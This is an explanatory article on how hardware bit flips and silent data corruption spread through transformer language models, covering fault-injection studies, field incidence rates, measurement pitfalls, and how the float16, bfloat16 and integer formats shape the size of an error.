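# Fault propagation and sensitivity to isolated large activations in transformer language models

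## What does it mean for one value in a transformer to go wrong?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all of its computation is arithmetic that combines billions of stored numbers, called weights, with numbers computed from the input text, called activations. The chips that do this arithmetic occasionally produce a wrong number. Fault propagation is the spread of that error through the calculations that depend on it, until its effect either dies out or changes the text that a user reads.

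### One token's path through the model

The model first looks up a vector for each token, usually a few thousand numbers long. This is the initial state of the token's residual stream, a vector to which every later layer adds its output. The stream then passes through a stack of similar blocks; Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, has 32. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) describes the layout of the Llama family, in which each block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, with a normalisation step before each.

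Normalisation brings a vector to a standard scale before a layer uses it. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, LayerNorm subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned gain $g$ and bias $b$ to each entry:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+b_i,\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_j,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(x_j-\mu)^2$$

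RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, leaves out the mean and the bias and divides by the root mean square:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_j^2+\epsilon}}$$

In both formulas $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The attention layer lets a token draw on the tokens before it. Three weight matrices turn each normalised vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies the current token's query with the key of every token up to and including the current one, which gives one score per token. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum, so that they become positive weights adding up to one. With these weights the layer averages the values, and a last matrix, the output projection, maps the result back into the residual stream. (Real models run many such "heads" side by side and join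 their results before the output projection.)

The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. An up-projection and a gate-projection each widen the normalised vector, a nonlinear function $\phi$ bends the gate's output, the layer multiplies the two wide vectors entry by entry, and the down-projection brings the product back to the width of the stream:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

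Sun and colleagues inject faults only into these projections because, by their count, the projections in the attention and feed-forward layers together account for 94% of the computation in Llama2-7B at a length of 1,024 tokens.

After the last block, the model normalises the result once more and multiplies it by a final matrix to produce the logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, the model outputs the token with the highest logit, so a wrong value inside the network changes the next token only if it changes which logit is highest.

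What a wrong value can do depends partly on where the normalisation sits. In a pre-norm model, the layout described above, each layer normalises its own input and leaves the stream unscaled, so the new stream is $x+F(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$, where $F$ is the attention or feed-forward layer. A post-norm model normalises the stream after each addition, giving $\mathrm{Norm}(x+F(x))$. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied pre-norm models in *TrainSDC* and point out that most errors outside the query and key calculations reach the addition without passing through a normalisation, so they enter the stream at full size.

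Text generation repeats this forward pass many times. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt tokens together, stores their keys and values in memory, and produces the first new token. Each decode step then runs the newest token through the blocks and produces one more. The model reuses the stored keys and values, known as the KV cache, instead of recomputing the earlier tokens at every step. Huang, Di and Li (2026) point out in *Not All Errors Are Equal* that an error during prefill can remain in the cache and affect every later step that reads it, and that an error that changes an output token is fed back into the model as the next step's input.

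### Faults, errors and failures

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the physical event or defect, such as a worn-out circuit. An error is the wrong value that results, and a failure is wrong behaviour that could be observed from outside the system. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from ByteDance's training clusters that involved all three. A defective graphics processor (GPU) miscalculated a remainder in a step meant to keep token numbers within the range of the vocabulary. The program then tried to look up a vector beyond the end of its table and crashed. The line of code where it crashed was correct, which sent the engineers looking for a software bug.

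That crash was lucky in one sense, because it revealed the fault. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study by NVIDIA and university researchers, uses the fault classification of the Open Compute Project, an industry body. A fault is benign if the output stays the same, corrected if a protection mechanism repairs it, and a detected unrecoverable error if the hardware notices it but cannot repair it. It is silent data corruption if it makes the output wrong without being detected.

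A benign fault is also called "masked", but the literature uses two different standards for the term. Tung and colleagues count a fault as masked only if every bit of the program's output memory matches a fault-free run. Sun and colleagues count it as masked if the model still gives the right final answer to a multiple-choice or mathematics question, however many activations changed. The same fault can therefore count as silent corruption in a hardware study and as masked in a study of language models. The looser standard suits language models better, since users see only the text, but percentages measured under the two standards can't be compared directly.

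Experiments also distinguish faults by where they occur. A computation fault corrupts a result once, as the chip calculates it. Huang and colleagues simulate this by flipping bits in an activation immediately after a layer produces it. A memory fault corrupts a stored number, typically a weight, and has an effect each time the model reads that number, which for a weight usually means at every token. A computation fault can also have a lasting effect if its result goes into the KV cache, because the error then stays there for the rest of the answer.

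Time gives a different division. Transient faults are isolated events on healthy hardware, and the usual suspects are cosmic rays and temperature. Permanent faults come from a lasting defect. Most simulation studies of language models assume the transient kind, yet the field evidence points the other way. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describe a system that checks calculations during ByteDance's training runs, and every incident it caught recurred on the same GPU. "Permanent" is a statement about the defect, though, and the errors themselves may come and go. On one faulty GPU Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times under identical settings, and a single run went off course. Zheng and colleagues replayed the workloads that had exposed defective GPUs and found that some devices erred every time and others in about one replay in a hundred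 million. (Their sample could not have shown transient faults, since they had collected GPUs already known to be defective.)

Finally, a fault may be random or deliberately chosen. Researchers can measure the effect of a typical fault by flipping bits chosen uniformly at random across the model. An attacker, or a researcher simulating one, can instead search for the few bits whose change does the most harm. Such searches show how fragile a model is at its weakest points, but not how often random faults would occur there.

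### What error-correcting memory leaves uncovered

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores a few extra check bits with each word of data and uses them to check the word when it is read back. The common codes can repair one flipped bit per word and detect, but not repair, two. Sun and colleagues therefore assume that single flips in memory never reach the model, and they inject only double flips into weights. If anything, this understates the protection ECC provides, because a code that detects a double flip can at least report the error, so the corruption is not silent.

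ECC protects stored data but does not check whether the chip multiplied correctly. In the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined, the number of ECC errors was unrelated to the silent corruption, and clock speeds, temperatures and hardware exceptions all looked normal. The affected operation varied across the eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues analysed. Most made errors in matrix multiplication or attention, and one made them in RMSNorm.

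It is less certain that ECC memory is safe. Zheng and colleagues state that ECC-protected memory was not a source of silent corruption in their cases. But Lei and colleagues, at the same company, traced the corruption on one of their eight machines to ECC-protected memory. A number saved during the forward pass came back with one bit changed, and ECC did not catch the error. We can't infer much about frequency from one case, but it is a reason not to treat single-bit memory faults as impossible.

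A hardware fault can corrupt many values at once and flip several bits in a single value. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU by holding individual signals at 0 or 1, then examined the resulting memory. About half of the corrupted values had become zero. Of the remaining finite values with flipped bits, fewer than 40% had exactly one flipped bit. Corrupted values also tended to appear at regular intervals. Lei and colleagues saw the same on a real GPU, whose faulty matrix unit produced runs of four neighbouring wrong numbers across a large output. Experiments usually flip one bit in one activation, a convenient simplification that is good for learning how a transformer reacts to a disturbance but is a rougher guide to what broken hardware does.

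### How often it happens

The best current field figure for GPUs comes from Lei and colleagues, whose system found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or roughly one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible training failure. The rate fell as operators removed the bad devices, from 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment to five in the second. The total of 18 is probably an undercount, because the system checked some operations only by sampling and did not cover every part of the model. Other methods found another faulty GPU.

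Older figures are roughly similar, though not directly comparable. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) cites Meta's count of six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's count covers only corruption that stopped the job, and if ByteDance's experience is typical, most corruption doesn't stop the job.

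Meta (2025) also puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older problem of radiation-induced bit flips, and attributes the increase to denser silicon in accelerators. Meta gives no time period for either number, so neither is strictly a rate. The problem affects more than one manufacturer's hardware. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), a paper on Meta's use of AMD's MI350X accelerators, lists silent data corruption among the new failure modes that engineers had to resolve at scale.

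Testing GPUs before deployment doesn't rule out silent corruption later. Zheng and colleagues found that a quarter of the cases they tracked appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service, while 40% appeared only after about a year of use. They attribute these later cases to ageing circuits. All the counts per GPU-hour or per week come from training. Answering a user's prompt involves the same kind of forward pass, but these defects depend on the exact operations and input values, so the rate in a chat service could well differ.

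Simulation studies start from a different kind of number. Many use a bit error rate, the probability that any given bit is flipped. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, list typical ranges for several kinds of hardware and inject errors into model weights at rates from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-4}$. A model with eight billion weights of 16 bits each has 128 billion bits, so these rates translate into very different amounts of damage:

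| Hardware, as listed by Wen and colleagues | Bit error rate | Expected flipped bits in the model |
|---|---|---|
| ECC-protected main memory | $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-11}$ | 0.13 to 1.3 |
| On-chip memory at normal voltage | $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 13 to 1,280 |
| On-chip memory at reduced voltage | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 1,280 to 12,800 |
| Systems exposed to radiation | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 128,000 to 1.28 million |

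The top of the injected range is nearly 13 million bits flipped at once. The fleet reports describe nothing like this. Sun and colleagues instead inject exactly one fault per inference, because they consider two faults within the same few seconds very unlikely. Their results therefore give the chance of damage once a fault has occurred. Estimating how often users would see damage requires multiplying that chance by the rate of the same type of fault in the field, but the field studies count incidents and defective devices rather than single flipped bits.

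### Two sources of very large values

A fault can make an activation enormous, for instance by flipping a bit that sets the number's scale. But trained models also produce enormous activations on healthy chips, so size alone doesn't indicate a fault. These are called massive activations. They appear at a few fixed positions, and the model may rely on them.

Both kinds of large value pass through the same normalisation formulas, whose divisors depend on every entry of the vector. An entry much larger than the rest largely determines the divisor, and therefore how much the other entries are scaled down. The arithmetic is the same whether the large entry came from a defective circuit or from training. However, the later layers adapted during training to the model's own large values, while a fault can produce one where training never did.

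## How is sensitivity to faults measured?

Silent corruption is too rare for researchers to learn much about a model by waiting for natural faults, so they create faults deliberately. In a fault-injection experiment, they run a model normally, run it again with one number corrupted, and compare the results.

### One injection, step by step

LLMFI, the tool that Huang and colleagues built for their study, follows a typical sequence. It begins with a fault-free "golden run", in which the model answers a question under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always produces the same text from the same prompt, so any difference in a second run must come from the fault.

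The experimenter next chooses a site, a bit and a moment. The site is a block, a layer within that block, and one number in the layer's output or weights. The moment can be prefill, the first new token, or any decode step. Models normally produce the first new token at the end of prefill, so LLMFI separates the two by running one pass over the whole prompt to fill the KV cache and a second, much shorter pass over the last prompt token to produce the first token of the answer. A fault in the first pass mainly damages the stored context, while a fault in the second directly affects the first token, which is often the whole answer in a multiple-choice test.

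LLMFI corrupts an activation with a hook, a small function that the PyTorch library runs immediately after a layer finishes. The hook flips the chosen bit, and the next layer receives the altered output. For a memory fault, a similar hook changes a weight just before the layer uses it. The run then continues as usual, and the experimenter scores the answer. Sun and colleagues use the same kind of hook for activations. When they corrupt a weight, they flip its bits back after each run so that the next trial starts with an intact model.

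Each fault injection takes little time. LLMFI increases the time Phi-3.5-mini takes to process a prompt from about 0.8 to 0.9 seconds. Sun and colleagues ran more than 13 million injections in roughly 4,800 GPU-hours, or about 1.3 seconds each. They needed that many because each injection tests only one site, and a model has billions of them.

### From stored weights to machine instructions

Flipping bits in a stored weight is the simplest kind of injection and directly imitates a memory fault. Flipping bits in a layer's output is meant to imitate a computation fault, but it assumes that the fault produced one wrong number in an otherwise correct result. *GoldenTransformer* (Howard, 2025) offers a broader set of disturbances at this level, including adding noise to activations, setting them to zero, corrupting the mask that controls which tokens attention may use, and switching off whole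 attention heads. These are useful stress tests, though Howard acknowledges that random noise doesn't capture the full range of real bit-level faults.

Some models compute matrix products in integers, which allows faults to be injected before the result becomes a floating-point number. The chip multiplies 8-bit integers, adds the products into a wider integer, and then converts the sum to floating point. A bit flip in the integer sum shifts it by a fixed power of two, while a flip after conversion can multiply the value by an enormous factor. The choice of where to inject the flip therefore affects how severe the simulated fault is.

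Other tools inject faults into the program itself. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier one, LLTFI, as injecting them into the intermediate code that a compiler produces before it generates machine instructions. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked at the level of NVIDIA GPU machine instructions. While models of up to three billion parameters were running, they flipped bits in registers, the small storage cells that hold an instruction's inputs and results. A register may hold part of an activation or a memory address, and a tool that changes only layer outputs can't corrupt an address.

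With one fault per run, 21.7% of the runs ended abnormally, and with eight faults per run, 85.6% did. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of disrupting the run, eight would disrupt about 86% of runs, so the faults seem to act almost independently. Many of these failures were crashes. When Chai and colleagues flipped low-order bits, about 17% of the injections caused a crash or another detected error, while fewer than 1% caused silent corruption in any of the models. Crashes usually happen because a corrupted address points to memory the program may not read or write. An experiment that alters only finished activations cannot produce this kind of failure.

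Chai and colleagues also traced 200 cases of silent corruption to their causes. In 178 of them, the fault had produced a wrong number, typically one far too large. In the other 22, it had corrupted an address without making it illegal. In one such case, the GPU computed the correct value but wrote it to the wrong place in memory.

Layer-level injection also misses those address errors, but they make up only 11% of the silent cases. It misses more by leaving out crashes, though a user would at least notice those. For silent corruption alone, changing numbers in layer outputs is a reasonable approximation, as long as the experiment allows for a single bad register corrupting several outputs at once.

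Instruction-level testing is also very slow. Summarising one passage took trillions of instructions, so Chai and colleagues tested individual questions and passages, whereas Sun and colleagues could test a hundred questions per benchmark. The percentages also differ in meaning, since instruction-level tests measure the share of register flips that disrupt a program, while tests at the other level measure the share of wrong layer outputs or weights that spoil an answer. Converting between them requires knowing how many register flips reach a layer's output.

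### Two large campaigns

Most of what is known about random faults in models of ordinary size comes from two studies at the layer and weight level. Sun and colleagues chose fault sites uniformly at random from the attention and feed-forward projections. Huang and colleagues chose theirs from all parts of a transformer block, including the normalisation layers, and treated the three stages of inference separately.

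| | Sun and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Falcon3-7B | Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B, Gemma 7B |
| Tasks | Five multiple-choice sets; mathematics, translation, summarisation, question answering | Nine multiple-choice sets; two mathematics and two coding sets |
| Computation faults | One or two flipped bits in an activation | One flipped bit in an activation |
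| Memory faults | Two flipped bits in a weight | One flipped bit in a weight |
| Injections per input | 500 to 3,000 | 10 for each setting |
| Largest reported loss | 13.09% of the fault-free score | 5.01 percentage points, averaged over three models |

Sun and colleagues found that scores fell by 2.28% on average across all their tasks, models and fault types. The average loss was 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks and 3.2% on generative tasks, where the model writes out its answer. Qwen2.5-7B had the largest loss, 13.09%, under memory faults on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Falcon3-7B lost 9.36% in the same test.

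Huang and colleagues' largest losses were 4.25 points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 points on generative ones. These look smaller than Sun and colleagues' maximum partly because they are on a different scale. The 5.01-point loss was on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where the three models' average accuracy fell from 42.4% to 37.4%, a relative loss of nearly 12%.

The difference in scale does not explain everything. On GSM8K, the only generative benchmark that both studies used, Huang and colleagues' three-model average never fell by more than about 3.6% of its fault-free value. They flipped one bit in a weight, while Sun and colleagues flipped two. This difference clearly matters, because Phi's average loss over all 13 tasks rose from about 1.6 to 3.6 points when Huang and colleagues flipped two bits instead of one. The studies also used different models and, in at least one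 case, a different number format, since Qwen2.5-7B uses bfloat16 and Huang and colleagues ran their main tests in float16. The published figures are not enough to determine how much each difference contributed.

### What the measures leave out

The silent-corruption rate is the share of injected faults that cause silent corruption, so it depends on how a study defines corruption. Chai and colleagues count any changed token, so a harmless synonym raises the rate. Sun and colleagues check only whether the final answer is right, so a model that gets 30% of questions wrong without any faults already has a measured corruption rate of 30%.

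Partly for this reason, Sun and colleagues report their main results as normalised performance:

$$\text{normalised performance}=\frac{P_{\text{fault}}}{P_{\text{fault-free}}}$$

Here $P$ is the task's score, such as accuracy or a measure of translation quality. A value of 0.98 means that the model lost 2% of its score. This is a net figure, so if faults spoil five answers and happen to correct five others, the score stays the same. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy rose under computation faults, and the average change over all fault types was only 0.04%. That small change is weak evidence that faults leave the model's answers unchanged.

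Accuracy also counts all wrong answers equally. Sun and colleagues read the failures on GSM8K and found that most were fluent solutions with a mistake in them, but Qwen2.5-7B under memory faults more often produced repeated or meaningless tokens. A user would spot such output immediately but might act on a fluent wrong solution.

To follow an error before it reaches the answer, researchers compare activations. Xia and colleagues use the relative tensor change:

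$$R_x=\frac{\lVert x_{\text{fault}}-x_{\text{clean}}\rVert_2}{\lVert x_{\text{clean}}\rVert_2}$$

The double bars denote the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An $R_x$ of 0.01 means the error is 1% as long as the clean vector, and a value above 1 means the error is longer than the clean vector.

However, a low $R_x$ after normalisation can be misleading. For example, a vector of 4,096 entries, each either 1 or −1, has length 64. If a fault changes one entry from 1 to a million, $R_x$ jumps to about 15,600. RMSNorm (ignoring its learned gain) then rescales the faulty vector to length 64, the same as the clean one, and $R_x$ falls to about 1.4. The faulty vector still points almost at right angles to the correct one, even though $R_x$ has fallen, because the corrupted entry accounts for almost the entire vector and the other 4,095 have shrunk nearly to zero.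 When two vectors have equal length, $R_x$ can never exceed 2, however wrong the direction. Checking only the length would miss the fault entirely. Cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores length, would reveal it, because its value would be about 0.02 instead of the 1 that identical directions give.

The measure can also understate damage in a vector that contains a massive activation even without a fault. Suppose one entry is 1,000 in the clean run and the other 4,095 have size 1. Reversing the sign of all the smaller entries gives an $R_x$ of only 0.13, because the large entry dominates the denominator.

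Sensitivity is harder to measure during training because two healthy runs with the same settings may not match exactly. Xia and colleagues repeated their clean runs and used the largest difference between any two as a noise floor. They also measured the damage at its peak and at the end of training, and the two measurements gave different rankings. Faults in queries and keys caused modest disturbances at first but the largest deviations at the end, so peak damage alone would have been a poor guide to which parts of the model to protect.

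Perplexity measures how well a model predicts an existing text. For a text of $N$ tokens, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always had ten equally likely tokens to choose from would have a perplexity of 10. Perplexity detects small losses of confidence that don't change any answers. But the model receives the correct preceding text at each step, so a wrong token never affects later predictions, whereas it would if the model were generating its own text.

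Howard tested GPT-2, an early and small language model, by measuring the logarithm of its perplexity on 100 short lines of text. He injected bit flips into each of ten layers in turn, with 30 random repetitions, and found a statistically significant increase for only one layer. This is weak evidence because he flipped only mantissa bits, which set a number's digits but not its scale, and so excluded the most damaging flips. Also, with ten tests at the 95% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant by luck, if the tests are independent.

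### How many injections are enough?

Suppose 20 of 1,000 random injections cause a failure, a rate of 2%. Another 1,000 would probably give a slightly different number. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error, with $p$ the observed rate and $n$ the number of injections, is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.02\times0.98}{1000}}\approx0.009$$

The true rate is therefore plausibly anywhere from 1.1% to 2.9%. An experiment of this size couldn't reliably distinguish between layers with failure rates of 2% and 2.5%.

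The formula breaks down when no injection causes a failure, because it then gives a margin of zero. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that could plausibly produce no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ injections without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After 1,000 injections without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

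Both calculations assume independent trials. Sun and colleagues ran 1,000 injections on each of about 100 questions per benchmark, giving about 100,000 runs for each combination of model and fault type. If these runs were independent, the margin of error around a 2% failure rate would be less than 0.1 percentage points. But the runs share only about 100 questions, some of which may be much easier to disrupt than others. Running more injections on the same questions gives a more precise failure rate for those questions, but doesn't make the questions more representative.

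Huang and colleagues instead used larger question sets, with only ten injections per question. HumanEval has 164 problems, which gives 1,640 runs for each model, stage and fault type. If about 5% of runs lose a correct answer, the margin of error is about one percentage point either way. That is precise enough to establish a five-point loss, but not to interpret the difference between Phi's 50.0% under computation faults and 49.4% under memory faults at the first token.

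### Rare collapses and weak baselines

An average loss of 2% could mean that every answer became slightly worse or that one run in 50 failed completely. For random bit flips, the second is usually closer to the truth, because most flips have almost no effect and one of the 16 bit positions in a float16 number causes much of the harm. A uniform sample of 1,000 single-bit flips would include only about 60 at that position.

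Averaging can also exaggerate or hide a collapse, depending on whether the average is taken over perplexity or its logarithm. If 99 runs have a perplexity of 10 and one has a perplexity of a million, the average perplexity is about 10,000, though 99 of the runs were fine. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 11.2, which hides the collapse almost entirely. Reporting the share of runs that exceed some perplexity limit avoids both problems.

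Random sampling is very unlikely to find the rarest weak points. If a model with seven billion parameters depends critically on one weight, a campaign as large as Sun and colleagues', with all thirteen million random injections made into that model's weights, would have only about one chance in 500 of hitting it. Researchers who study such weights therefore search for them directly.

Measured sensitivity also depends on when faults are injected. Huang and colleagues allow up to 512 tokens for a HumanEval answer and inject the fault at a random decode step, so in a short answer it may arrive after the useful part is finished. These harmless injections lower the average measured effect. In multiple-choice tests they nearly eliminate it, because later decode steps come after the model has given its answer. Accuracy there changed by at most about a tenth of a point, which Huang and colleagues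 attribute to noise in extracting the answers.

A model that was already doing badly has little left to lose. Suppose a fault reduces the model to guessing in a fraction $q$ of the runs. If its fault-free accuracy is $a$ and a guess is right with probability $c$, then

$$\text{accuracy loss}=q\,(a-c)$$

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Phi scored 84.0% without faults and 79.4% with computation faults at the first token. With $c$ at 50%, that 4.6-point loss would correspond to guessing in about 14% of the runs. XCOPA, a test of everyday cause and effect in several languages, also offers two choices, but Gemma scored only 53.2% on it without faults, so its accuracy could fall by only 3.2 points even if every injection reduced it to guessing. Huang and colleagues therefore warn against drawing conclusions about resilience from tasks that a model can barely do.

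One way around the problem is to test only questions that the model answers correctly without a fault. Chai and colleagues did this for their accuracy tests, and they had little choice, since GPT-2 solves about 1% of GSM8K. But a handful of questions chosen this way may be unusually easy or otherwise unrepresentative. Chai and colleagues rank GSM8K among the more robust of their six tasks, whereas Sun and colleagues found it the most vulnerable of their nine datasets. The two studies also used different models and injected faults at different levels, so the contradiction may be due more to the experiments than to the nature of mathematics problems.

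## How large an error does one flipped bit make?

One flipped bit can change a number by less than a thousandth or multiply it by more than $10^{38}$. The size of the error depends on which bit flips, which number format the model uses, and the number's original value.

### Sign, exponent and mantissa

Most open models use float16 or bfloat16, two 16-bit formats that work like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, a group of exponent bits sets the scale, and the remaining mantissa bits give the digits:

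$$x=(-1)^s\times 2^{\,e-\text{bias}}\times(1+m)$$

Here $s$ is the sign bit, $e$ is the exponent field read as a whole number, and $m$ is the mantissa read as a fraction between 0 and 1. The bias is a constant that allows negative powers of two. Float16 has five exponent bits, ten mantissa bits and a bias of 15, while bfloat16 has eight exponent bits, seven mantissa bits and a bias of 127. Engineers number the bits from 0 on the right, so in both formats bit 15 is the sign and bit 14 is the highest exponent bit.

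Flipping the sign bit turns $x$ into $-x$. Flipping a mantissa bit changes the number by at most half its size. The highest mantissa bit turns 1 into 1.5, and the lowest one in float16 turns 1 into about 1.001. Flipping an exponent bit can change the number far more. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derive that flipping exponent bit $j$, counting from 0, multiplies the number by $2^{2^j}$ if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. For the top exponent bit, the factor is $2^{16}=65{,}536$ in float16 and $2^{128}\approx3.4\times10^{38}$ in bfloat16.

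### Flipping the top exponent bit by hand

In float16, 0.5 is $2^{-1}$, so its exponent field holds 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first bit gives 11110, which is 30, and the number becomes $2^{30-15}=32{,}768$. In bfloat16, the exponent field for 0.5 holds 126. Flipping its first bit adds 128, and the number becomes $2^{127}$, or about $1.7\times10^{38}$.

For values from 1 up to but not including 2, the float16 exponent field holds 15, and flipping its top bit changes it to 31, which is all ones. Both formats reserve an all-ones exponent for infinity if the mantissa is zero and "not a number" (NaN) otherwise, so exactly 1 becomes infinity and every other value in this range becomes NaN. For values of 2 or more, the top exponent bit is already 1, so the flip clears it and the value shrinks towards zero.

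| Stored value | After the flip in float16 | After the flip in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.02 | about 1,311 | about $6.8\times10^{36}$ |
| 0.5 | 32,768 | about $1.7\times10^{38}$ |
| 1 | infinity | infinity |
| 1.5 | NaN | NaN |
| 3 | about 0.00003 | about $6\times10^{-39}$ |
| 100 | about 0.0015 | about $3\times10^{-37}$ |

(An exponent field of zero follows a special rule so that the formats can represent zero itself. This is why 0 becomes 2, and why 3 shrinks slightly more than the usual factor would suggest.)

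Only a flip of bit 14, the top exponent bit, can make a small number enormous. That bit is 0 in every number with magnitude below 2, and flipping any other bit leaves the magnitude below 2. Larger numbers can also grow sharply when other exponent bits flip. For example, flipping bit 13 turns 4 into 1,024 in float16 and into about $7\times10^{19}$ in bfloat16. Flipping bit 14 in a massive activation of several thousand reduces it to nearly zero, which could also do harm if the model relies on that activation.

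This arithmetic casts doubt on one explanation for why some models tolerate faults better than others. Sun and colleagues suggested that flips might change Falcon3-7B's values less because, of their three main models, it had the widest spread of weights and activations. But for weights below 1, a larger starting value gives a larger result after the flip. A wide spread would help only where many values exceed 2, which is more plausible for activations than for weights. Yet on GSM8K, Falcon held up better than Qwen2.5-7B under memory faults and slightly worse under computation faults, the opposite of what we would expect if the spread were responsible.

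### How infinity and NaN arise

A flip can also lead to infinity indirectly. The largest finite float16 number is 65,504, so doubling 32,768 overflows. Chips usually add up matrix products in float32, which can easily hold an error of that size, but the result can still overflow when it is converted back to float16. Float32 offers almost no extra range for bfloat16 errors, because both formats have eight exponent bits. Overflow happens at much smaller values when a calculation computes squares, as LayerNorm and RMSNorm do, because the square of any number above about $1.8\times10^{19}$ is too large for float32.

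NaN appears when a calculation has no defined answer, such as infinity minus infinity or zero times infinity. Softmax can also produce NaN, because programs normally subtract the highest score from every score before exponentiating, and if the highest score is infinite, that step computes infinity minus infinity. Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN, so it spreads quickly. Infinity can disappear, however, since a finite number divided by infinity is zero. Programs can easily recognise both special values, but a wrong activation of 1,311 is harder to detect because it looks like any other number.

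### Bit 14 in the experiments

Huang and colleagues injected computation faults during prefill and tested the float16 bit positions separately. On BoolQ, flips at bit 14 reduced Phi's accuracy from 84.0% to 62.79%, while flips at other positions left it between 80.46% and 92.89%. The 92.89% may be a misprint, because it is almost nine points above the fault-free score and random damage should not improve a model that much. The drop at bit 14 is more credible, since it also occurred on the ARC science questions and in the other two models.

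Bit 14 can account for nearly all the harm that random flips do. A random flip in a 16-bit number hits bit 14 one time in 16, and a sixteenth of the 21.2-point drop from flipping that bit is 1.3 points. Phi also lost 1.3 points on BoolQ when Huang and colleagues chose the bit at random at the same stage. Two flips in one weight did roughly twice as much damage as one because they have two chances of hitting bit 14.

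Sun and colleagues sorted the wrong answers on GSM8K by the highest bit that had flipped. Bit 14 was the most damaging, and flips confined to the mantissa never produced distorted output (repeated or meaningless tokens). Mantissa flips also appear among the fluent but wrong solutions, but they may not have caused those mistakes, because the count includes questions that the model gets wrong without any fault.

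### Why bfloat16 does worst

Sun and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B in three floating-point formats and found float16 the most resilient and bfloat16 the least. Huang and colleagues report a matching order, with quantised integers the most resilient, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16.

A flipped bit causes smaller errors in float16 than in bfloat16 because float16 has a smaller range. The largest finite error in float16 is about 65,000, and a flipped bit can turn a typical weight of 0.02 into 1,311. That error is large, but later calculations stay within the range of ordinary arithmetic.

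Float32 and bfloat16 have the same range, so a flip of the top exponent bit is equally bad in both. A random flip hits this bit one time in 32 in float32 and one time in 16 in bfloat16, which gives float32 an advantage when exactly one flip is injected per run. At a fixed bit error rate, the advantage disappears because a float32 model has twice as many bits and therefore twice as many flips.

### Integers limit the size of the error

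Quantisation stores weights in fewer bits, usually as integers that share a scale factor. *SANAI* (2026), which proposes a way of protecting quantised weights, uses a standard scheme for 8-bit integers (INT8). Each weight is stored as an integer between −128 and 127, and multiplying that integer by the scale factor gives the weight's approximate value. Flipping bit $j$ changes the integer by exactly $2^j$, regardless of the integer's value.

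Suppose the largest weight that shares a scale is 0.5. The scale is then $0.5/127$, or about 0.0039, and a weight of 0.02 becomes the integer 5. Flipping the top bit turns 5 into −123, so the weight becomes about −0.48. This change is slightly more than the largest weight in the group, and no single flip can cause a larger one. In bfloat16, the worst flip would turn the same weight into $6.8\times10^{36}$.

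The limited range fits Sun and colleagues' results with GPTQ, a method for compressing a trained model's weights. They flipped two bits in a weight of Qwen2.5-7B and compared 4-bit, 8-bit and bfloat16 versions on four multiple-choice benchmarks. Both quantised versions kept almost 100% of their own fault-free performance, while the bfloat16 version lost more. This measure leaves out the slight loss of accuracy caused by quantisation itself.

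*BitFlipScope* (2025), a study of how to locate corrupted weights, takes the opposite view. It uses an 8-bit Llama model on the grounds that quantisation amplifies the effect of flips, because each bit of a shorter number carries more of its value. This is true among integer formats. If the largest weight is the same, a random flip typically moves an 8-bit weight by 41% of that maximum and a 4-bit weight by 66% (root mean square over the bit positions). But the argument fails when integers are compared with floating point, where flipping the top exponent bit can cause a far larger error than any other flip.

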